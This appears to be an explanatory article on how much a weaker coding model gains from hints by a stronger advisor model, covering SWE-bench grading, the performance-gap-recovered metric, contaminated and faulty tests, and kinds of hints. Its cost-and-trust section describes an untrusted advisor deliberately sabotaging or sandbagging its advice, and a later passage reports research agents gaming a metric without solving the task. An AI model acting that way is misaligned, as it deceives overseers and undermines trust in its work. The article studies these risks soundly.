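# How much a weaker AI model gains from hints written by a stronger one

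## The arrangement: a weaker model works, a stronger model gives hints

A weaker language model can work on a task while a stronger one only writes hints for it. Researchers have studied this arrangement largely on software repair, where a model receives a bug report and a program's code and has to change the code to fix the bug. Software repair suits these studies because tests can show whether a repair works, and because a repair takes many steps, at any of which a hint might help.

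Suppose a user of a Python plotting library reports that the text in a figure gets larger every time they save it. The weaker model receives the report and a copy of the library. It searches for functions that set font sizes, opens three files, edits one and reruns the user's example, but the text still grows. The stronger model then reads the report and the record of the work so far, and writes a one-paragraph hint without opening or editing the library's files itself. According to the hint, the font code is fine, but the routine that saves a figure raises the resolution and never restores the old value. The suggested fix is to restore the value there, then save twice and compare the two files. The weaker model edits the save routine, runs the comparison and submits its patch.

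A hint here is any text from the stronger model that the weaker model reads while it does the task itself. It may be a location, a plan, a test or a correction, and the paragraph in the example mixes several of these. The names for the two roles come from *The advisor strategy* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic. The executor calls the tools and carries the task from start to finish, and the advisor only gives it guidance.

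"Weaker" and "stronger" refer to how well each model does alone, on the same tasks and under the same conditions. Price is a poor measure of this. In *An Empirical Study on Strong-Weak Model Collaboration for Repo-level Code Generation*, Gandhi, Naik and colleagues (2025) ran several models alone on the same 300 repair tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% of them for about $140, while o4-mini resolved 45.3% for about $33.

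### The coding agent

A language model only produces text, so a coding agent combines one with a program that turns some of that text into actions. The program sends the model the bug report and a list of tools, typically a command line and a file editor. The model outputs a tool call, such as a search for a function name. The program runs the search and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then outputs its next call. This repeats until the model submits a patch or reaches a limit on steps or money. SWE-agent, an early system of this kind, caps each run at $4, according to Gandhi and colleagues.

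In this loop, a hint is text added to the conversation alongside the bug report and the tool output, and the model can ignore it.

Some repair systems have no such loop. Gandhi and colleagues used Agentless Lite, a fixed pipeline that retrieves up to five files likely to be relevant and prompts the model for an edit, repeating the prompt up to ten times if the edit is badly formed. A model in that pipeline never runs a test or explores a wrong file, so nothing partway through could show that it is stuck and needs help, and any advice has to come before the first attempt. Results from such pipelines are therefore evidence about plans written in advance, but they provide little evidence about advice given to an agent during its work.

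### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

The usual test of software repair is *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of twelve popular open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers keep and discuss code. Users describe problems there in "issues", and developers propose changes in "pull requests", which a project's maintainers may merge.

The researchers collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They split each pull request by file path. Changes to files with words such as "tests" in their path became the tests for the task, and all other changes became the reference solution. A script then installed the project as it stood before the fix, added the new tests and ran them, applied the reference solution and ran the tests again.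 The researchers kept a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. They also removed tasks whose first run gave certain naming errors, because a solver would have had to guess the exact name the human developer chose. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django.

A model that attempts a task sees the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests or the reference solution. The issue averages 195 words and the code 438,000 lines. The reference solution changes about 33 lines on average. A few very large fixes raise that average, but the typical solution edits one function and about 15 lines. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the code to change, so a hint that names the right file can save a lot of searching.

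Each task also has a field called "hints_text", which holds comments that people wrote on the pull request before its first commit. Jimenez and colleagues thought these comments might contain useful suggestions but left them out of their experiments. The comments are not hints in the sense used here, because no model wrote them.

A script grades each patch by restoring the old code, adding the hidden tests, applying the patch and running the test files. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, check that the patch fixes the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after, check that the patch has not broken anything else. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. To resolve a task, the patch must pass every test of both kinds. A missing result counts as a failure, and so does a patch that the script cannot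 apply. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that the model's patches resolve.

The scoring gives no partial credit, so a hint that turns a hopeless patch into a nearly correct one adds nothing to the measured gain in resolve rate, while a hint that corrects the last wrong line adds a whole task. The tests check only behaviour, so a model can follow a hint to a repair very different from the human one and still get full credit.

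Jimenez and colleagues also showed how much can depend on knowing where to make a fix. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a keyword search chose the files it saw, 4.8% when it saw the files that the human fix had edited, and 5.9% when the researchers cut those files down to the edited lines and fifteen lines on either side. The rates are low because the models were from 2023 and worked without tools or a loop. Claude 2 had the same programming skill in all three conditions, so some of what a hint does may be to let the weaker model use a skill it already had. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. A hint may also supply something the weaker model could never have worked out, and the resolve rate alone can't distinguish between these effects.

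Several variants of the benchmark are in use:

- SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from eleven of the twelve projects, which Jimenez and colleagues chose to be more self-contained and to concern functional bugs.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that OpenAI released after professional developers had vetted them, three to a task, to remove vague issues and faulty tests, as *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) recounts.
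- SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks across nine programming languages.
- SWE-bench Live takes its tasks from recent issues and grows over time, so that a model is less likely to have met the fixes in its training data.
- SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks that need longer exploration of more complex code, according to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026).

Resolve rates on different variants are not comparable, and even the vetted tasks have faults that make small differences less reliable.

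### Routing, distillation and weak-to-strong generalization

Three other ways of combining a weaker and a stronger model are easy to confuse with hints.

Routing gives the whole task to one model. A router, often itself a language model, reads the issue, judges whether it is simple or complex, and sends it to the weaker or the stronger model accordingly. In a cascade, which is similar, the weaker model tries first and the stronger model takes over if that attempt fails. In both arrangements, the weaker model contributes nothing to the patch on tasks that the stronger model ends up solving. A routed system's score is a blend of the two models' solo scores, and it can exceed the stronger model's score only because the models fail on different tasks, as they often do. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks and a smaller model, SWE-Llama 13b, resolved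 91, but Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama had resolved. Hints from a model that is stronger overall may therefore mislead the weaker model on a task it would have solved alone.

Distillation means training the weaker model on the stronger model's outputs. This changes the weaker model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior, and the weaker model can then work without the stronger one. A hint doesn't change the weights and affects only one task, so if the stronger model is withdrawn, the weaker one returns to its solo score. A bad hint can therefore spoil only the task it was given for, while a flaw picked up in training can show up in any later task.

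Weak-to-strong generalization reverses these roles. The weaker model labels examples, and the stronger model trains on those labels to test how far it can overcome the errors in them. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the set-up in 2023 as a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Studies of hints use its measure, the performance gap recovered, but hints are meant to improve the weaker model and don't require training.

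Anthropic also contrasts the advisor arrangement with systems in which a large "orchestrator" model breaks a job into pieces and hands them out to smaller models. Those smaller models also read text from a stronger one, but the orchestrator decides what happens next and puts the results together. With an advisor, the weaker model controls the task and consults the stronger one when it needs to.

The line between giving a hint and doing the task is not always sharp. In the most successful method in the study by Gandhi and colleagues, the stronger model wrote the first patch and the weaker model revised it until the format was correct. With o3-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the pair, this matched the stronger model's solo score at about 60% of its cost. But the text the weaker model received was the solution itself, so it would be a stretch to say that the weaker model did the repair. The 40%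 saving is evidence for some division of the work between the models, but it should not be attributed to hints.

### Cost and trust

People who build agents mostly use hints to save money. In the solo runs by Gandhi and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini resolved 15.3% of the 300 tasks for about $4.50, and o4-mini resolved 45.3% for about $33. That is roughly 10 cents per resolved issue for the weaker model and 25 cents for the stronger one, but the weaker model left 254 issues unresolved. If short advice helped it resolve some of those, the added cost would be modest, because the weaker model would still write nearly all of the text. Anthropic puts a typical piece of advice at 400 to 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, and companies charge for model use by the token). The stronger model must also read the weaker model's work before it can give useful advice, which adds to the cost, and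 in a long session it may read far more than it writes.

The advised run can even cost less than the weaker model working alone, presumably because good advice cuts short a fruitless search. Anthropic reports that its mid-priced model Sonnet cost 11.9% less per task on SWE-bench Multilingual with the larger model Opus as its advisor than without. But the two runs also differed in other ways. Sonnet alone had extended reasoning available, while Sonnet with an advisor had it switched off and used a system prompt written for that setup. Reasoning uses tokens, so some of the saving may come from switching it off rather than from the advice.

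The other reason for using hints is trust. In this literature, a model is trusted if its developers have good grounds for believing that it will not deliberately work against them, and untrusted if nobody has established this. An untrusted model may be well-meaning, but its users have to allow for the possibility that it is giving bad help on purpose. A weaker model may be easier to vouch for than a stronger one, so developers would rather have the weaker model use the tools and take hints from the stronger one.

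A recent attempt to vouch for some of the most capable models partly explains why it should be easier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning from pursuing aims that their developer did not intend. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public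 version gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than they would have formed from the public evidence alone.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, then there is less reason for confidence as models improve, and more reason for confidence in a weaker model than in a stronger one. The limitations Anthropic lists for its own case include that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. This argument suggests that a weaker model needs less proof of safety, but it does not show that any given weaker model is safe. METR's review also did not examine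 pairs of models.

Saving money and guarding against an untrusted model can require different designs. Someone who only wants to save money can let the stronger model write the whole patch and leave the formatting to a cheaper one. Someone who distrusts the stronger model needs a trusted model to choose and carry out every action, so that the untrusted one can affect the result only through a short text that others can inspect. Even a short text can do harm if its reader isn't capable enough to see what is wrong with it. An untrusted advisor might recommend an edit that passes every test but opens a security hole. It might also give advice slightly worse than its best on task after task, a form of deliberate underperformance that Anthropic calls "diffuse sandbagging". The executor can't easily tell an advisor that is holding back from one that doesn't know the answer.

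## Measuring the gap and the share of it that hints recover

Suppose hints raise a weaker model's resolve rate from 40% to 50%. If the stronger model resolves 55% of the same tasks alone, the hints have closed most of the distance between the two models. If it resolves 90%, most of the distance remains. The performance gap recovered (PGR) takes this into account by dividing the gain from the hints by the capability gap, which is the difference between the two models' solo scores:

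PGR = (hinted score − weaker model's solo score) ÷ (stronger model's solo score − weaker model's solo score)

In the example, PGR is 0.67 (10/15) if the stronger model scores 55% and 0.2 (10/50) if it scores 90%. A PGR of 0 means the hints left the score unchanged, and a PGR of 1 means the weaker model with hints did as well as the stronger model alone. PGR is negative when hints lower the weaker model's score.

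PGR comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), who trained a larger model on a smaller one's flawed labels. To see how well the larger model could do, they trained another copy of it on correct answers. PGR was the fraction of the performance gap between the small model and this copy that training on the flawed labels closed.

The share of the gap recovered varied widely with the task and the training method. The largest models often recovered more than half of the gap on 22 sets of language questions, but usually only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

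PGR is calculated the same way for hints, but a PGR of 1 means something different. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the ceiling was the same student's score after better training, so the student had the capacity to reach it. With hints, the ceiling is the stronger model's score. The weaker model may lack the skill to carry out even a perfect hint, so a low PGR can reflect bad hints, hints that the model ignored, or a task beyond its ability. The weaker model may also solve some tasks that the stronger one fails, so the stronger model's score isn't a strict upper limit.

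### A worked example: Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor

Anthropic has published a SWE-bench Pro result for Sonnet 5, its mid-priced model at the time, with the more capable and more expensive Fable 5 as advisor. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, the pair comes within 10% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* gives Anthropic's figure as about 92% of Fable 5's solo performance, with roughly one call to the advisor per task. Neither article includes Sonnet 5's solo score, so readers can't tell how much the advice added.

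Krohn, in *Fable 5 as Advisor*, a podcast episode, passed on all three scores from Anthropic's developer team. On 482 tasks, Sonnet 5 passed about 75% alone and 84% with advice, and Fable 5 passed 92% alone. The gain is therefore 9 points out of a gap of 17:

PGR = (84 − 75) ÷ (92 − 75) = 9 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.53

Rounding makes the PGR slightly uncertain. The rounded scores give 84/92, or 91.3%, rather than the reported 92%, so the unrounded scores probably give a PGR nearer 0.55. The figures are also second-hand and come from the company that sells both models. If they are right, Fable 5's advice recovered a little more than half of the gap.

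That sounds much less impressive than 92% of Fable 5's performance, although both describe the same result. Sonnet 5 already reaches 82% of Fable 5's score without any advice. Expressing the advised score as a percentage of the stronger model's score credits the advice with everything the weaker model could already do. If a weaker model scored 92% of what the stronger one does on its own, its developer could give it useless advice and still report "92% of the performance".

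Adding easy tasks raises the weaker model's score as a percentage of the stronger model's, even when the advice is no better. Sonnet 5 resolved about 362 of the 482 tasks alone and 405 with advice, against 443 for Fable 5. If someone added 518 tasks so easy that every model always resolves them, the totals would be 880, 923 and 961 out of 1,000. Sonnet 5's score with advice would rise from 91% to 96% of Fable 5's. PGR would still be 43/81, because tasks that are resolved in all three conditions, or in none, cancel out of both the numerator and the denominator. This is a good reason to prefer PGR to a percentage of the stronger model's score.

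### When PGR misleads

PGR is unstable when the two models' scores are close. An error of 2 points in the hinted score shifts PGR by 0.12 if the gap is 17 points, but by 0.5 if it is 4 points. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation notes that the benefit of advice shrinks as the executor's capability approaches the advisor's, so PGR's numerator and denominator tend to shrink together. For a closely matched pair, the gain in points, with its margin of error, is more informative than PGR.

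PGR can also exceed 1, because the two models may fail on different tasks. In the experiment by Jimenez and colleagues, Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama 13b resolved 91. They had only about 38 successes in common, so between them they resolved about 163. If SWE-Llama had kept all its own successes and hints from Claude 2 had added every task Claude 2 could resolve, its PGR would have been (163 − 91) ÷ (110 − 91), or about 3.8. A PGR above 1 is therefore not a sign of a mistake, and it doesn't mean that the weaker model has become the more skilled of the two.

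The size of the gap depends on the benchmark, even for the same two models. Mercor, which runs the software benchmark APEX-SWE, put Fable 5 at 54.8% and Sonnet 5 at 43.6%. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports both a basic solve rate for each model and a "tasteful" solve rate that also accounts for design preferences and a judge's view of the code.

| Benchmark | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 | Gap in points | Source |
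|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, 482 tasks | 75% | 92% | 17 | Krohn |
| APEX-SWE | 43.6% | 54.8% | 11.2 | Mercor |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic | 39.5% | 46.5% | 7 | Ehrenberg |
| Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful | 17.4% | 29.1% | 11.7 | Ehrenberg |

A gain of 5 points from advice would be a PGR of 0.29 on the SWE-bench Pro tasks and 0.71 on the basic version of Senior SWE-Bench. The grading can also change which model counts as stronger. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a basic solve rate of 56.8%, well above Sonnet 5's, but its tasteful solve rate is 15.9%, slightly below Sonnet 5's. If GPT-5.5 advised Sonnet 5, the gap would be negative under the tasteful grading, and PGR would make no sense.

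The choice of tasks also affects the result. Testing hints only on tasks that the weaker model failed and the stronger one resolved can overstate the gain, even though those are the tasks where the stronger model clearly has something to offer. The weaker model may resolve some of them on a second try without help, and if it has hints on that try, those successes will count as gains from the hints. This selection also leaves out the tasks that the weaker model can resolve alone, where a bad hint would do visible harm. A fair test includes some tasks that the weaker model had already resolved, and runs it again on all the tasks without hints for comparison.

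The solo scores also depend on settings. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports Fable 5's scores on the 50 hardest tasks in FrontierCode, a coding benchmark. Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort, a setting that makes the model deliberate less, and 30.9% at maximum effort, where each task cost about three and a half times as much. A hypothetical weaker model that scored 8% on these tasks alone and 11% with hints would have a PGR of 0.86 against Fable 5 at low effort and 0.13 at maximum effort. Studies of hints therefore need to state the effort setting for each model, including the stronger model when it worked alone.

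A model's score can change even when its name doesn't. Fable 5 scored roughly 10 points lower on APEX-SWE after its re-release than at its debut in June 2026. Mercor attributes the drop mainly to a new safety classifier, which flags some harmless coding requests and sends the blocked prompts to the less capable Opus 4.8. The drop reduced Fable 5's lead over Sonnet 5, which scored 43.6%, from about 21 points to 11. Combining one model's June score with another's later score could therefore make a PGR wrong by a factor of two.

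A high PGR on one set of tasks also may not carry over to another, especially if someone has worked hard to raise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used PGR in its original setting, where a strong model learns from a weak one's labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days. The researchers then tried two of the agents' ideas on new tasks in mathematics and code. One idea worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was only half a point, which was within the noise.

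The agents also found ways to score well without solving the assigned problem. On the mathematics questions, for example, one noticed that the most frequent answer was often the correct one. Developers who repeatedly adjust the wording of hints to raise PGR on a single benchmark run a similar risk of finding wording that works only on that benchmark.

### Sampling error

A resolve rate is an estimate based on a sample of tasks. If a model resolves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate the model would show on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If a model resolves 24 of 50 tasks, or 48%, the standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 50), or about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, which here is from 34% to 62%. That range is wider than any of the gaps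 between Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in the table.

Running the model several times on the same tasks reduces this error only a little. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may resolve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Repeated runs average out this randomness, but most of the error usually comes from which tasks were sampled, and those stay the same across runs.

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of its attempts at half of all such tasks and on 6% of its attempts at the other half, for an average of 48%. On a random sample of 50 tasks, the standard error is 7.1 points with one run per task and 6.2 points with five. Even with an infinite number of runs it would be 5.9 points, and only adding more tasks would reduce it further.

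Anthropic reported that Sonnet scored 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual with an Opus advisor, averaged over five trials of the same 300 problems. That is about eight more problems solved per trial. Averaging over five trials makes it less likely that chance in individual runs produced the gain, but it can't show whether the advice would help as much on different problems.

Comparing the two conditions on the same tasks helps more. A hard task then lowers both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of its effect. The remaining variation comes from differences in how much the hints help on each task and from chance in individual runs.

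The PGR for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 is uncertain even in the most favorable case. In that case, the advice never made Sonnet 5 fail a task it would have resolved alone, and Fable 5 resolved every task that Sonnet 5 resolved with or without advice. The gap then consists of 81 tasks, and the advice recovered 43 of them. The standard error of that share is about 0.055, which gives a 95% interval for PGR of roughly 0.42 to 0.64. The models' successes almost certainly overlapped less neatly than this, which makes the interval wider. With the same percentages on only 50 tasks, the gap would contain eight or nine tasks, and the interval would run from about 0.2 to almost 0.9.

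Small tests are also weak evidence that a change does no harm. When Anthropic limited the length of the advisor's output on a set of hard reasoning problems, it detected no loss of quality, and the differences in accuracy between settings were within noise. But it tested each setting on a sample of only 40. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error for a sample that size is about 8 points, so the test could have missed a substantial loss. Anthropic advises developers to check the result on their own work.

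### Percentage points and common scales

The difference in capability that a 10-point gap represents depends on where the scores fall. A model that goes from 50% to 60% resolves a fifth of the tasks it used to fail, while one that goes from 89% to 99% resolves nearly all of them, which is presumably much harder. Near the top of a benchmark, two models can have similar scores only because there are few points left to gain.

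One remedy is to convert each score to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Sonnet 5 has log-odds of 1.10 alone and 1.66 with advice, and Fable 5 has 2.44. On this scale, the advice covers 42% of the distance between the models, rather than the 53% measured in percentage points, because each point between 84% and 92% counts for more than each point between 75% and 84%. The better measure depends on the question. Percentage points show how many more bugs will be fixed, but log-odds may be better for judging how close the weaker model has come to matching the stronger one.

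Some scales take this further by covering many benchmarks at once. A typical method, borrowed from educational testing, gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. An analyst then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the published scores. The same difference in ability might separate two models by 23 points on a benchmark of medium difficulty, where they score 50% and 73%, but by only 6 points on an easier one, where they score 90% and 96%.

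The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, is a scale of this kind. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives Fable 5 a score of 161 on the index, 2 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. The same article reports that Fable 5 leads by 80.3% to 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark, which is a gap of almost 22 percentage points. Index points and percentage points are different units, so the sizes of the two gaps can't be compared directly. Still, the two models are close in general capability as the index measures it, but far apart on the software benchmark.

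The gap between two models on software repair is a better guide to what hints will do on that task than the gap between their general scores, since a model with a similar general score could still know much more about fixing bugs. A common scale is more useful for comparing studies that tested different pairs of models on different benchmarks. But it can't replace the solo scores in the PGR formula unless someone also measures the hinted model on enough benchmarks to place it on the same scale.

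### Remembered fixes and faulty tests

All these measures depend on the assumption that resolving a task shows skill at software repair. The SWE-bench tasks come from public projects whose fixes are also public, so a model's training data may include them. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for this reason and because of faults in the tests.

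OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether models remembered fixes. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the human fix, and up to 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it knew. The three models tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the fix, including the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 also resolved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve. In one, the tests required a new parameter, "edit_only", which the issue did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django.

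If a stronger model remembers a fix and writes "add a parameter called edit_only" in a hint, a weaker model that doesn't remember it can pass the tests too. This raises the resolve rate and PGR, but recall wouldn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Remembered fixes can also lower PGR. They raise the stronger model's solo score, and if its hints are too general to pass on the remembered details, the weaker model can't recover part of the gap. A high or low PGR on old tasks is therefore weak evidence of how good the advice is. Recent issues, such as those in SWE-bench Live, make a better test if people wrote the fixes after both models' training data ended.

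Memory matters most where an issue is vague and its tests are strict. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that its o3 model had not consistently resolved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% (about 82 tasks). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected correct repairs. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the issue.

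The tests for one task, from the code checker Pylint, import a function called "get_annotation". The issue does not mention that name, so a good repair that gives the function a different name fails. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes only one bug, but its tests cover three because the human developer fixed all three together. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

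These percentages apply to tasks that o3 found difficult, so they overstate the benchmark's overall fault rate. But difficult tasks are also where a stronger model is most likely to outperform a weaker one, and they may account for most of the gap between two capable models. Faulty tasks distort PGR when a model can resolve them only by remembering or guessing what the tests check for. Those that no model ever resolves cancel out and don't affect it.

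OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but later withdrew the recommendation. It had found fewer and milder signs of remembered fixes in Pro, and no model had produced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these in depth and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 of them broken. In a separate review of the same 286, with five software engineers assigned to each task, the engineers found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some tests are so loose that incomplete repairs pass. Other tests are too strict and some task descriptions are vague, as in SWE-bench Verified.

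Removing the 249 tasks that OpenAI's engineers rejected from the 731 leaves 482, the same number used in the comparison of Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic may have dropped those tasks, though the match could be a coincidence. Dropping them would help explain why Fable 5 scored 92% in that comparison when The Decoder reported a score of 80.3% at its launch. Combining the launch score with Sonnet 5's 75% and 84% would give a PGR of 9 ÷ 5.3, or 1.7, and could lead to the mistaken conclusion that the advised model had overtaken its advisor.

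### Patches that pass the tests but would not be merged

A patch can pass sound tests and still be one the project's maintainers would refuse. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by AI models as they would review real contributions. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the oldest of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

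Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

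The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The study covers only three of the twelve projects, and its models are now more than a year old. METR found some sign that maintainers' acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best of their time. The evidence that maintainers would not merge many passing patches is much stronger, and the finding held for all three projects.

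The gap that hints could recover can depend on whether tests or maintainers judge the patches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 51 patches that passed the tests, and Claude Opus 4 produced 60. But METR found very little improvement in the share that maintainers accepted, because many of Opus 4's additional successes had poor code quality. If Opus 4 had given hints to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gap to recover would have been clear under the tests but almost zero under the maintainers' judgment.

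METR does not think its results show a fixed limit on what the models can do. It expects that better prompting would fix many of the code quality problems, and each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. A stronger model could give that kind of review in a hint. But if the weaker model's patch already passes the tests, improving its quality will not change the resolve rate or a PGR calculated from it.

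## What a hint has to contain and how long it has to be

A hint about a bug might name the file to edit, explain how the program reaches the fault, or supply a test that fails until the bug is fixed. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared five such kinds of hint, which they call information signals. These were the five that earlier studies of repair agents had discussed most often. The researchers gave an agent one signal at a time and measured how many more tasks it resolved. In the main experiment they used oracle signals, taken from the benchmark's own solutions and tests, so they were correct by construction. In a follow-up experiment, a stronger model had to find the signals itself.

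### Five information signals

| Signal | What the agent receives | Source of the oracle version |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction test | Tests that fail because of the bug, with their code and the command that runs them | The benchmark's fail-to-pass tests |
| Regression test | The names of tests that must keep passing, and the command that runs them | The benchmark's pass-to-pass tests |
| Edit location | The file, function and line range of each place to change | The regions that the reference solution changes |
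| Execution context | The chain of function calls that leads to the fault, with about 15 lines of code around each call | A record of the calls made while the fail-to-pass tests run on the unrepaired code |
| API usage | The function calls that the repair needs, with their arguments, rough position and definitions | The calls that the reference solution adds or changes |

The execution context was the hardest of these to extract. When a Python program crashes, it prints a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running and the line each had reached. Li and colleagues ran the hidden tests on the unrepaired code and kept this trace, masking the parts that came from the tests. But many bugs make a library function return a wrong value without crashing, so the error appears only in the test that checks the value. For these bugs, the researchers logged the calls that led to the lines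 the human fix had changed.

The agent was SWE-agent, with a limit of 120 steps per task. The researchers presented each signal in the opening prompt as a colleague's finding and told the agent to trust it fully. An agent that received edit locations, for example, had to edit every listed place and no others. The results therefore mostly reflect the value of the information, not whether the agent chose to use it. The experiment covered 1,243 tasks: 459 from SWE-bench Verified, 353 from SWE-bench Live and 431 from SWE-bench Pro. About half of the Pro tasks were in Go. GPT-5 worked on all three benchmarks, GPT-4o on Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Live and Pro.

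### What correct signals add

Every signal raised the resolve rate, but the reproduction test raised it far more than the others. The pattern was similar for bug fixes, new features and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does).

| Signal | Bug fixes | New features | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Regression test | 29.2% | 15.6% | 29.9% |
| Edit location | 37.1% | 21.6% | 39.0% |
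| API usage | 37.7% | 21.2% | 50.0% |
| Execution context | 39.8% | 22.6% | 40.9% |
| Reproduction test | 67.3% | 59.5% | 70.4% |

On new features, the reproduction test more than quadrupled the resolve rate, while no other signal even doubled it. The tests specify exactly what the new code should do, which a feature request usually leaves open.

The agent's behavior also changed with the signal it received. Without a signal, it read an average of 8.0 files, made 8.8 edits and ran 11.5 test commands per task. Given the edit locations, it read half as many files but made slightly more edits. Knowing where to work saved it some searching but didn't make the repair much easier. Given the reproduction test, it read 4.4 files, made 6.2 edits and ran 4.7 test commands.

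Information about API usage helped less on SWE-bench Verified than on the other benchmarks, and less than edit location did on Verified. Li and colleagues attribute this to the popular libraries in Verified, such as Django and SymPy, whose functions the models already know. Excluding functions built into the language, about 82% of the calls in the API signals were to functions defined in the project itself. A model working on an unfamiliar project has to look these up, so a hint that names them can be useful.

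Execution context seemed to help most when the program had crashed. On SWE-bench Live, GPT-5 resolved 64.0% of the 72 tasks with a real crash trace, but 39.9% of the 281 tasks where the researchers recorded the calls themselves. Bugs that cause a crash may be easier to fix anyway, however, and the study does not separate this from the effect of the execution context.

When the agent had all five signals, it resolved at least 97% of tasks in each of the four pairings of model and benchmark tested. The gain from combining signals is not simply the sum of their separate gains. On the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 resolved 31.7% with execution context alone and only 34.1% with edit locations as well. Both signals mainly help the agent find the right code. With edit locations and the reproduction test, GPT-5 resolved 80.0%, since it knew where to work and could check whether each change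 had the intended effect.

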